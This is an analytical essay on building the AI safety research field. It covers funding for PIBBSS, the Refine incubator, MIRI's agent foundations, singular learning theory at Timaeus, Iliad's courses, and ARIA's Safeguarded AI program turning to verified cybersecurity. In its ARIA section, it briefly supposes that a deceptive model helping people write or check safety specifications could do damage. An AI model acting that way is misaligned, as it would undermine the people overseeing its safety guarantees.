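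The 2024 projects lend some support to Kidd's view. Five of the 12 fellows studied how neural networks learn or represent information. The others included people working on consciousness, cultural evolution and the basic concepts of agency, so the fellowship was still far more varied than most. But PIBBSS concluded that it needed a better balance of research directions, and the later posts at the Fields Institute are all for mathematics related to interpretability.

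Whether this counts as drift depends partly on the program's goal. If PIBBSS exists to bring ideas from other disciplines into AI safety, then a physicist's theory applied to transformers is a success, even though interpretability is popular. But a funder who wants to build up an unpopular agenda should count retention in that agenda separately from retention in the field. Recruits who move into interpretability find colleagues and jobs, so they are more likely to stay in AI safety, but they don't work on the unpopular agenda.

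### Paying for it year by year

If the Long-Term Future Fund's $305,000 covered the whole first fellowship, the program cost about $15,000 per fellow, including a $9,000 stipend. That is about $25,000 for each of the 12 people the organisers thought they had significantly affected. PIBBSS later estimated that adding one more fellow would cost about $30,000, and supporting an affiliate for six months about $50,000.

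Two larger funders then backed PIBBSS. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $239,000 for the summer fellowship in March 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $460,000 for PIBBSS. Several evaluators recommend that fund's grants, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and sometimes other donors pay for them.

In 2024 PIBBSS had four institutional funders for its fellowship: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, a cooperative AI fund and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies. It still cut the closing retreat because money was short. The organisers later said they had underestimated the value of a proper ending. Fellows and mentors also asked for a more cohesive cohort and better support after the fellowship, and a final retreat might have helped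 with both.

Open Philanthropy gave PIBBSS about seven times as much in 2025 as in 2023. *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, records three grants totalling $1,686,290. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) included $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, but $994,000 of that was a pledge to match donations from others.

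| When | Funder | Amount | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $305,000 | First fellowship |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship |
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $460,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | $25,000 | General support |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,686,290 | Summer fellowship |
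| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,014,000 | General support; $994,000 depended on outside donations |

These are the largest published grants, not a full account of the funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports the fellowship's cooperative AI track, according to the foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*.

PIBBSS appears to have relied heavily on Open Philanthropy in 2025. Without any matching donations, Open Philanthropy would have provided nearly 99% of the two funders' combined grants that year. With the full match, it would still have provided about 62%.

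The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators also disagreed sharply about PIBBSS. The main group of six recommended $12,000, while a group of three concerned with freedom recommended $1,002,000. The fund deliberately favours projects that excite at least one evaluator, and a panel that required a majority might have given PIBBSS almost nothing.

Irregular income makes it hard to recruit responsibly. Applications for the 2025 fellowship closed on 26 January, but Good Ventures dates the large grants to April, and the fellowship was due to begin in early June. PIBBSS may have known about the money earlier, but it had at most a few months between the award and the start of the fellowship. Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on its admissions team, wrote that it usually had less than a year of runway even though its strategy depends on rare, slow successes. PIBBSS asked donors for $3 million to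 cover 18 months of operations, an average of seven technical staff and a fellowship for 20. Its minimum budget was $1.2 million for a year with four technical staff and ten fellows.

General research funders are unlikely to fill the gap. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed 18,476 proposals submitted to a major Australian funding program over five years. They measured how interdisciplinary each proposal was by how many fields it drew on and how distantly related those fields were. More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win grants, even after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

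Such data can't show whether the panels were biased or the broader proposals were weaker. Either way, a biologist who returns from PIBBSS planning to combine biology and AI safety should expect more difficulty with an ordinary grant panel than one who stayed within biology. If PIBBSS wants that person to continue, it also has to find money for the years after the fellowship.

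## Giving newcomers problems, texts and places to meet

Longer funding won't help a recruit who doesn't know what to work on. A mathematician who joins an agent-foundations program might be told to "work out what it means for something to have goals." That describes the agenda fairly, but nobody finishes it in a first year. The mathematician needs a piece of it that they can finish, such as a special case of an existing argument. They also need a text that presents the prerequisites in a sensible order, so that they don't have to reconstruct them from a decade of blog posts. And they need someone who can judge whether their results are correct and important.

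Competent judges can be the hardest of these to find. Adam Shimi, who ran a training program called Refine, complained in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that newcomers working alone get almost no feedback. Even established researchers get little on the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers post their work. Most feedback comes from asking other researchers directly, and a newcomer usually doesn't know any.

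Organisers have differed widely in how much they prepared for newcomers. Refine asked newcomers to invent their own agendas, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave them a written one. The researchers who brought singular learning theory into alignment began with a body of proven mathematics.

### Refine

In 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, hosted Refine, a three-month incubator for conceptual alignment research. This kind of research tries to work out what the alignment problem is and what could count as a solution. Other programs mostly apprenticed newcomers to established researchers, but Shimi wanted people who would start radically different agendas. Participants were paid about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing, and did not have to work on Conjecture's own research.

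The plan was for participants to spend the first month discussing the alignment problem and the assumptions behind existing approaches. They would then generate and test ideas, discard most of them, and finish with one that deserved another six months of funding. Shimi wrote in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* that he was mostly pushing participants to produce and revise ideas, and that making the ideas clear to others would get more attention in October. Outsiders therefore had limited material to criticise until late in the program.

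In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi judged that none of the five participants had met his original target. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

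The participants also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. In a leaving survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. These answers are weak evidence, since the participants had reason to be kind to the organiser who had just spent three months helping them.

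Shimi blamed his own choices for missing the target. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities already interested in AI risk, so a linguist or sociologist was unlikely to apply. Most participants scored well on the traits he thought independent researchers need, such as generating their own ideas and coping with the insecurity of working alone, but each had at least one trait to improve.

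Although the program was meant to produce original thinkers, he also thought he had taught participants too little at the start. Sessions mostly consisted of discussing two of his frameworks and commenting on participants' ideas. He later wished he had begun with explicit exercises, a quick tour of existing research, and early practice at finding flaws in proposed accounts of alignment. Mentors would then have spent less effort translating each idea into a form relevant to the problem.

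Shimi did not run a second cohort. Doing it properly would have taken more effort, MATS was already training conceptual researchers at a larger scale, and he considered his own research more neglected. He had also come to doubt the program's aim, since training people to find new agendas leaves them with the hard question of what would solve alignment.

The target was extremely demanding, since even newcomers to existing lines of work took more than a year to publish in the fields Bettencourt and colleagues studied. A score taken a few weeks after the program also misses later effects. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote a post for Refine, helped found the research group Timaeus a year later and has since worked on courses at Iliad, an organisation for mathematical alignment research. Timaeus and Iliad have each employed or taught more people than Refine did, but it is impossible to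 say how much credit Refine deserves for that.

A newer seminar, AFFINE, also focuses on the fundamental difficulties of alignment. Its participants live together, tutor one another and can talk to a mentor between sessions, so they don't have to wait long for a response to an idea.

### MIRI's agent foundations

MIRI gave newcomers much more to start from. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote a technical agenda that divided the problem into topics, such as how a system should reason about mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved and how to build a system that lets its operators correct it. MIRI also published a reading guide, held workshops and helped small groups elsewhere run their own. Before the rise of deep learning, much of the alignment research took place at MIRI and on two linked online forums, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD*.

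Some of these topics led to substantial results. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time. They proved that no efficiently computable betting strategy could win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. A mathematician could check the proof without knowing anything about AI risk.

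Much of the agenda was harder to enter because researchers first had to find the right definitions. For example, they had to define an agent that is made of the same material as its surroundings and can't hold a complete model of them. Resolution, a nonprofit that several leading theorists founded in 2026, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A newcomer who proposes a definition can't look up whether it is correct, and needs an experienced person to explain why earlier attempts failed.

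In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because they might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Its researchers still published some work on agent foundations, including a long illustrated introduction to embedded agency that autumn. But students outside MIRI could no longer be sure which questions were open, and they could not correct work they were unable to read.

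The worry behind the policy was reasonable, and people who publish openly share it. In *Announcing Timaeus*, which introduced their new organisation, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) acknowledged that progress in singular learning theory might accelerate AI capabilities. Their earlier funding request had included a fellowship to assess that risk. A small community loses much less by paying someone to look for dangerous results than by keeping most results private.

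The agenda's later setbacks also had causes other than secrecy. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that its newer lines of research, which it had kept private, had largely failed. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team left that summer to continue as independent researchers, because MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that such work could produce results in time. Most of the agenda's jobs had been at MIRI, and there were no university departments where its researchers could work instead.

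Others were already working on related questions. John Wentworth studies which concepts different minds would share, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI used to fund, leads the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy once offered newcomers a chance to work on her agenda through the PIBBSS fellowship, with a reading list, video lectures and a list of projects. A participant would typically write a more detailed or rigorous explanation of an existing idea, perhaps proving some basic results.

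That is close to an ideal first task, because a newcomer can finish it in a summer, Kosoy can judge it, and the next newcomer can read it. Yet very few people work on the agenda, so good preparation did not produce rapid growth.

### Singular learning theory and Timaeus

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics. Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about twenty years (AXRP, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, 2024). Many different weight settings in a neural network compute the same function, so the best settings form a shape with creases and crossings instead of a single point. According to the theory, the geometry of that shape determines which solutions Bayesian learning favours and how well they generalise to new data.

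Take a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, that multiplies its input by both, and suppose the right answer is always zero. Every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect, so the best settings form two lines that cross. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity as half its number of weights, which gives 1. Watanabe's measure, the learning coefficient λ, is only ½ here, because so many settings work equally well. With *n* data points, the learner roughly prefers the region of weights where this quantity is smallest:

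*n* × loss + λ log *n*

A simple solution therefore dominates at first, and a more accurate but more complex one replaces it once there is enough data. If the complex solution lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 5, the switch happens at about 4,200 data points.

Algebraic geometers already study creases and crossings of this kind, so they could contribute without learning a new subject from scratch. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, called the links between algebraic geometry and statistical learning surprisingly deep. But a large gap remained between theory and practice. Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian methods, and *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an introduction for newcomers, warned that applying the theory to alignment was "still speculative" even though its core theorems were proven.

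Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed using the theory for alignment. In June 2023 he and others held a two-week summit to teach it. According to *Singularities against the Singularity*, the organisers designed the first week, held online, for anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. Lectures covered thermodynamics and algebraic geometry and introduced alignment and interpretability. In the second week, participants met in Berkeley and applied the mathematics to a small neural network that interpretability researchers had already studied. The programme also included a weekend hackathon for building new tools.

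About 140 people attended the summit online and 40 in person, according to the organisers' later funding request on Manifund. The organisers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures, which newcomers could watch afterwards. The summit also led to a more specific agenda called developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training.

The organisers asked for a small amount of funding to test that agenda for six months. They wanted to know whether networks acquire their structure in phase transitions, which are abrupt changes like water freezing. They named two published findings to re-examine and promised to produce papers. By the end, they expected to know whether the agenda was viable.

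Manifund's grantmakers gave Timaeus $142,000, and it launched in October 2023 with a core team of four. Van Wingerden and colleagues listed 13 other collaborators, ten of them at universities or academic institutes, including five doctoral students at Melbourne. This was a better start than most new agendas get, although it owed a lot to one professor who already had a research group there.

Four months later, Timaeus had six staff and had published a list of open problems, a guide to learning materials, and a software package with introductory notebooks. A newcomer can use the package to estimate the learning coefficient of a network that nobody has examined and compare the estimate with the theory. Timaeus and its collaborators had tested the method on simplified networks with up to 100 million weights, for which mathematicians know the exact coefficient.

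They had also found hidden stages in the training of a small language model. The stages weren't always abrupt, so they stopped calling them phase transitions and borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology. Alongside the reading list, Timaeus pointed newcomers to the main objection to the theory. In an essay, the computer scientist Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why the functions that networks favour tend to fit the real world.

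In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that its methods worked on models with billions of weights. Two machine-learning conferences had accepted its papers, so people outside alignment had begun to judge the work. In one experiment, small transformers trained on a moderate number of tasks first learned a general rule and later switched to memorising the individual tasks. Timaeus explains this by the trade-off in the formula above. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, so the transformers switch to it only later.

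These results are more about deep learning than about safety, and Timaeus acknowledged that validating the science doesn't establish that it will make AI safer. It had started two projects with the UK AI Security Institute to find out. One examines whether the theory can be used to distinguish a model that memorised the answers to a test from one that learned the underlying skill. The other studies how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy them.

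Funding came more slowly than results. In early 2024 Timaeus paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and had funds only until October. It later asked for more money in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, to extend its runway from six months to about a year. By early 2025 it had eight staff, the last headcount it published, and a budget of around $2.5 million for the year. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000 that January. If Timaeus spent all of that in 2025, Open Philanthropy supplied about 62% of its budget.

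Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in the wider area, which also includes people who don't use singular learning theory.

In June 2026 Murfet, who had already given up a tenured post, and three of his colleagues from Timaeus helped found Resolution. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes their plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets, and singular learning theory is now one of several such bets. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

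Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. It admits that it could harm their prospects, because it will compete for the experienced researchers who might otherwise have founded groups and trained them. In the population model, that would mean more paid posts and a lower *b*, at least until somebody else trains newcomers.

### Iliad

Iliad, which describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, now does much of that teaching. It began with ILIAD, a 2024 conference in Berkeley that drew about 120 people. The programme combined singular learning theory and agent foundations with computational mechanics, the theory behind Adam Shai's work on transformers. Confirmed speakers included Murfet, Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy, and participants could propose and lead their own sessions.

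At such a conference, a student of any of these subjects spends five days in one building with a large share of the people able to judge a new result. ILIAD described the 2025 conference as having more than 100 people and advertised the August 2026 one in the same terms. Tickets to the first two conferences were free, with help for travel costs. Attendance is a poor measure of growth, though, because the organisers may have preferred to keep the event small.

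Reviewing papers proved harder to organise than a meeting. After the 2024 conference, Iliad took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers. The organisers had randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two others to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second issue, they planned to finish within two months and to pay about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an exceptional one. They also wanted a reviewer to write a public summary of each accepted paper.

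These ideas have since grown into a separate Alignment Journal, which has started inviting selected authors to submit their work, according to Murfet. *An Alignment Journal* explains that the journal partly aims to make the best results understandable to researchers in neighbouring fields and to funders. That could eventually help with the career problem, but at first a university hiring committee is unlikely to give much weight to a journal it has never heard of. Paying good reviewers can get more of their time, but only a handful of people are able to review some of these subjects.

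Newcomers can study the materials from the Intensive, Iliad's month-long course. About 20 people prepared them for the April 2026 cohort, and *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) makes them public. They include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. The course takes about 35 people at a time and covers several agendas, including agent foundations, so students can compare them before choosing one. Iliad selects applicants by its estimate of their mathematical strength.

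Graduates who do well can join a research fellowship. It began as a six-week residency with PIBBSS, where participants developed a research proposal with mentors. In summer 2026 it became a three-month fellowship. Iliad scheduled another cohort from September and then added three more, starting in October, November and December, in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its stated reasons were that little time may remain before very powerful AI arrives and that it had enough good applicants.

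On that schedule, all four cohorts overlapped in the first days of December. PIBBSS could not grow faster than its supply of mentors, and Timaeus said in 2024 that it was limited by a shortage of senior researchers, so Iliad will probably face the same limit. It is too early to know how many of these fellows will still be working on alignment in two years.

### How much to specify

| | What newcomers received | A typical first task | Who could judge it | What followed |
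|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | Discussion and comments, but no agenda | Invent a research direction | Shimi and other alignment researchers | One cohort of five, none with a radically new agenda |
| MIRI's agent foundations | A written agenda, a reading guide and workshops | Propose a definition or prove a theorem about idealised agents | A few specialists, many of them at MIRI | Some important theorems; small groups and independent researchers |
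| Singular learning theory | Established theorems, recorded lectures, open problems and software | Estimate a known quantity in a new network | Mathematicians, statisticians and conference reviewers | Timaeus doubled from four to eight people in under a year and a half |

The comparison supports preparing problems and texts before recruiting. But MIRI also had a list of topics, and Kosoy had small projects and lectures, so problems and texts alone are not enough. Singular learning theory also had people outside the alignment community who could judge its work. A mathematician could check the proofs, and anyone with the software could check a measurement, without first accepting an argument about superintelligence.

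There are other explanations. Singular learning theory may be a better idea, or an easier one. A researcher who can always produce another measurement, like Bob in Wentworth's thought experiment, will keep receiving grants whether or not the measurements help with alignment. MIRI wrote its agenda in 2014, when there were no large language models to test ideas on and few people took AI risk seriously. Timaeus started a year after ChatGPT, in an area close to interpretability, which was already popular. It also soon had millions of dollars, while Refine lasted one summer.

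The three cases are also a biased sample. People write about singular learning theory because it grew, and nobody has counted the other mathematical theories that people tried to apply to alignment and then dropped. A funder also couldn't easily copy its main advantage, which is that Watanabe and his collaborators had spent twenty years on the theorems before anyone offered them to alignment researchers.

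A founder without such an inheritance could still test the agenda cheaply before opening applications, by paying three capable outsiders to spend a month on the reading list and five candidate problems. If none of them finishes anything that another specialist finds useful, the existing researchers need to develop the agenda further before the program takes on a cohort.

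## Running a large program and changing its course: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA had enough money to fund dozens of teams at once, so it didn't have to wait for a few early recruits to attract others. Since mid-2024 it has funded at least 45 projects under Safeguarded AI, which is due to end in late 2027. In that time it has also cancelled its largest planned award, dropped a round of demonstrations on physical systems, changed directors and rewritten the program's thesis. Many of its researchers therefore joined when the program had different goals.

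### How ARIA divided £59 million

Each part of the program was supposed to supply something another part needed. Theorists would define mathematical languages for writing world models and specifications. Software teams would build a platform for those languages, with interfaces for people who aren't mathematicians. A new machine-learning organisation would develop AI that could work on the platform, and application teams would try the results on real systems. A group from law, economics and philosophy would study questions such as who should decide which risks are acceptable.

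| Part of the program | Money | Projects | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | – | 22 | Joint output: one dissertation-length definition of the languages |
| Platform and interfaces | £14.2m planned | 3–6 planned | 27 or 30 months, with a decision after 12 on whether to continue |
| Social and legal research | – | 6 | – |
| Machine learning | £18m planned | 1 planned, after a first phase for up to 5 teams | Cancelled; ARIA moved the money to tooling |
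| Physical applications | – | 9 in the first phase | Second phase cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | £22m | 8 | Until the end of November 2027 |

The platform figures come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice that advertised the call in early 2025. Applicants knew about the 12-month decision point before they applied, so ARIA could end a weak project after a year without breaking a promise. But it also means that someone who leaves a job to join a platform team can count on funding for only the first 12 of the 27 months.

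The figures are hard to fit within £59 million. The platform call, the machine-learning money and the cybersecurity projects add up to £54.2 million. That leaves £4.8 million for 37 theory, social and application projects, or about £130,000 each, which seems too little for university teams that often work for more than a year. ARIA may have spent less on the platform than it planned. It may also have paid for part of the platform with the £18 million from machine learning, so that the £54.2 million counts some money twice.

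After funding the platform and the machine-learning organisation, the original plan left £26.8 million for everything else, including the second phase of physical applications. Most of the £22 million for cybersecurity probably came from that remainder.

### Whom ARIA recruited

University researchers lead 16 of the 22 theory projects. Most of those universities are British, but two projects are in Tallinn and one is in Pisa. Independent researchers and small organisations lead the other six. ARIA lists projects on category theory, probability and programming languages, with no mention of AI in titles such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics". Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex is applying computational mechanics, the theory behind Adam Shai's work on transformers, to world models. Vanessa Kosoy received a grant for the learning-theoretic agenda.

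ARIA had therefore found the mathematical experts that guaranteed safe AI lacked. It could recruit them easily because the work was close to what they already did. That similarity will also make it hard to tell later whether they have stayed with the agenda. A category theorist who keeps proving theorems about probabilistic systems after 2027 may be continuing the agenda or returning to an earlier career, and the papers could look much the same.

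For the platform, ARIA wanted software companies with strong mathematicians or interface designers. It was also willing to let early-career researchers lead projects, or to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time. It expected some winning teams to hire people after the project began. This helps an agenda with few jobs, because an established group can create posts for newcomers.

The six social and legal projects came from a wider mix of organisations. According to ARIA, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI worked on AI systems that obey the law, and Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studied how to combine different people's preferences about safety. Mirco Giacobbe, a verification researcher at the University of Birmingham, leads a theory project and joined a social and legal project on checking an AI system's safety without exposing private information.

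Nine application teams started in 2025, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the more unusual recruits was HASH, a start-up that works on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, which let the team test whether anyone would want a verified system before spending years building one. It also built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients and looked for places where verified AI could help. ARIA reports that HASH is now working with industrial partners.

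Of the first 18 theory projects on ARIA's September 2026 list, seven had closed and 11 were active. The closed projects include Kosoy's and one at Edinburgh on the core mathematical representation for the whole program. A project may have closed because its contract ended, so the closures don't show that ARIA was dissatisfied with the work. Still, some members of the community the program seeded already need another source of money, more than a year before the program ends.

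### The cancelled machine-learning award

The £18 million award was nearly a third of the program's budget. DevelopmentAid's notice *Safeguarded AI Programme* (June 2025) describes a search for one founding team or organisation to lead the machine-learning work. ARIA wanted it to be a nonprofit with strong governance and security. In an earlier phase, ARIA had offered up to five teams 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals.

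ARIA then stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the program's director at the time, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. He had told Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose nobody, and the technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

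Dalrymple attributed the change to the speed of AI progress. The capabilities of every frontier model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the skills he had wanted a specialised team to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million into the platform and its theory, to build better tools for whatever AI models other organisations produced.

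The agenda also lost a possible employer through this decision. If the winner had succeeded, guaranteed safe AI would have had a new nonprofit with enough money to employ machine-learning researchers for several years. The nonprofit would have depended entirely on ARIA at first, but it could have looked for other funders in a way that 22 separate university projects can't.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

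In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of physical applications. The first nine teams had been doing preparatory work for systems that would control or advise on energy networks, supply chains and the like. ARIA had hoped that demonstrating such systems would support its case for companies to offer powerful AI through a restricted service that supplies only verified solutions to particular problems. Customers would still get much of the AI's value, with far less risk than from a chatbot that answers almost anything.

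That argument was stronger while developers might still keep their most dangerous models from the public. ARIA concluded that AI progress had shown they would not. A restricted service does little to protect the world if anyone can use a similarly capable model without the restrictions. ARIA therefore decided to focus on defending important software against attacks, where it thought verified tools were most urgently needed.

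In the spring, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and that Dalrymple had led the program for almost three. It describes ARIA's programs as "designed to outlive their founders". Ammann already knew the program well, so this handover was an easy test of that design.

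ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who took over in February 2026. She had started and led HACMS, a program on verified software at the US defence research agency DARPA. According to ARIA, skilled hackers tried and failed in 2014 to seize control of a helicopter running HACMS software while two test pilots flew it. Fisher's expertise closely fits the turn to cybersecurity, but it is unclear how much she influenced it. Dalrymple had already proposed a verified firewall in November 2025, after ARIA announced Fisher's appointment but before she started.

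### The 2026 thesis

In its new thesis of May 2026, ARIA removed machine learning as a separate technical area and renumbered the others. TA1 is now tooling, and TA2 is applications, which had been TA3. ARIA said it changed the plan partly because of the speed of AI progress and partly because international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely.

ARIA's plans for the tooling became more ambitious. Existing proof software was designed for human mathematicians who write text files, while ARIA wants a system that many AI agents can use at once. For example, if an agent wanted to record that a controller never opens two particular valves together, ARIA's shared database would accept the statement only with a valid proof. Other agents could then rely on it without proving it again. If someone changed the description of the valves, the system would recheck only what the change affected.

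People would still have to judge whether the specification matches what they want, so part of the program studies how software can show them surprising cases and hidden assumptions.

Much of the original mathematics remains, and ARIA still names energy grids and clinical trials as possible later applications. But ARIA used to describe narrow success as agreement about how the world should deploy advanced AI, and it now describes it as useful tools and convincing demonstrations, starting with cybersecurity.

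ARIA also lists some unsettled assumptions, including that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it, but people would also use AI to help write specifications and look for mistakes in them, and a deceptive model could do damage there. The program therefore depends more on other alignment research succeeding than its focus on guarantees might suggest.

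### Eight cybersecurity teams

On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams to build important software and prove its main security properties. It planned to fund three to six of these "blue teams", at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one "red team" to attack their work. Applicants had six weeks to write a proposal of at most five pages, and ARIA promised decisions by the end of July.

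ARIA argued that defenders could gain the advantage in software security if they could prove that a program always behaves as intended. Attackers normally have the advantage because they need to find only one mistake, but a correct proof rules out whole classes of mistakes. The argument covers only attacks on the code, and ARIA excluded phishing, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. It cited an estimate that attacks using none of these account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost would remain even if the program succeeded completely.

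The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. A red team, which can see the whole process, then spends a week trying to break the component. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees on a new target with ARIA's staff. A team that starts in September 2026 has time for about eight cycles before the end of November 2027.

This arrangement gives ARIA some of the independent criticism that a program run by one director needs. The same organisation can't serve on both sides, and the red team can look for false assumptions and omissions in the specification as well as mistakes in the code. If the red team keeps finding serious omissions, that will be evidence against the claim that people can specify safety well enough, at least for software. But ARIA's staff still approve every new target, so a team could go from one achievable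 target to the next without facing a test that might end the program.

ARIA eventually funded eight projects with £22 million, exceeding both the budget and the number of teams in the call. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA expected a typical team to have two to four people, so eight teams would employ roughly 16 to 32. It also expected each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, which over eight cycles is up to £1.6 million, or about half of a £3 million award. The program may produce a lot of verified software, but it will add fewer researchers to the community than a reader might expect from £22 million.

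In September ARIA reopened the call for more blue teams, with a first deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way, may make no awards in a given round, and may pause or close the call early. On 2 December ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page still listed the program's funding as open. A team funded in the first round that started in January would have at most 11 months to work.

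### Who directs the program now

Ammann was the last director ARIA named, but it is unclear whether she still has the job. ARIA's team page listed her as programme director on 15 October 2026. By 2 December it listed four people and no director, although an older notice of her appointment remained further down the page. ARIA gave no explanation there, and she may have left, taken leave, or been left off the list by mistake.

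The four people include Dalrymple as technical adviser and Agustín Martínez Suñé as science and technology lead. Martínez Suñé was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 and joined ARIA's team between June and October 2026, after working as a researcher at Oxford. He is an example of one program training someone whom another later hires, and evidence that the two programs share a small pool of people. This could become a problem if several of them left at once.

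If Ammann has left, the program will need its third director in less than a year, with only a year of work remaining. Most teams should be able to continue until their existing contracts end. It would be harder to choose new targets every eight weeks, persuade companies to use the results and find later funders for the theorists, because these jobs depend heavily on a director's knowledge and contacts.

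### What ARIA honoured and what it cancelled

ARIA treated signed contracts very differently from opportunities it had only advertised.

| Who | What ARIA kept | What it withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling teams, including the theorists | Contracts, funding and objectives through the change of director | – |
| Nine teams on physical applications | Funding until their scheduled end, with possible extensions for a few | The chance to compete for a second phase |
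| Applicants for the machine-learning award | Any first-phase grant they had already received | The £18 million award |

Another funder could copy much of how ARIA changed course. ARIA let existing projects finish, considered extra time for the strongest teams, and explained its reasons in public. Researchers with contracts could continue their work while ARIA changed the larger plan, and they had time to look for something else.

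The applicants for the machine-learning award were treated worst, but ARIA was probably right to cancel it. Dalrymple expected to reject them all, so letting them finish would have wasted more of their time. As a hypothetical example, if ten teams had each put three people on a proposal for two months, they would have spent a total of five person-years before the late cancellation and received no grant.

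ARIA could have asked the question sooner. The surprising progress Dalrymple described had built up over 12 months, and the competition had been public since at least June. A scheduled review halfway to the deadline, with cancellation as an option, might have saved applicants many weeks. A funder can also limit applicants' losses from a cancellation by paying finalists to write proposals, as ARIA offered to do in the first phase, or by keeping proposals short, as it did for cybersecurity.

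A late cancellation also affects people who never applied. ARIA had been looking for a founding team, so it was asking people to consider leaving their jobs to start an organisation. Anyone considering a similar move now knows that a funder can cancel the largest award in a program because of a few conversations. They may decide to stay in their jobs, and ARIA would not know that the cancellation had deterred them.

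Most published accounts of these changes come from ARIA or from universities announcing their grants. Disappointed applicants who hope to apply again have good reason to stay quiet, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence that applicants were satisfied. The cybersecurity call attracted enough strong proposals for ARIA to fund more teams than planned, but it was aimed at security engineers and experts in proving software correct, who may have had no connection with the cancelled competition.

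### Verified software outside ARIA

AI companies and security firms have started doing similar work for their own reasons. Three of them published large results within three weeks in autumn 2026, around when ARIA's first cybersecurity teams were due to finish their first cycle.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. A week later, the security companies Zellic and V12 released a proof about everything a Linux computer does while running one ordinary compiled program. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

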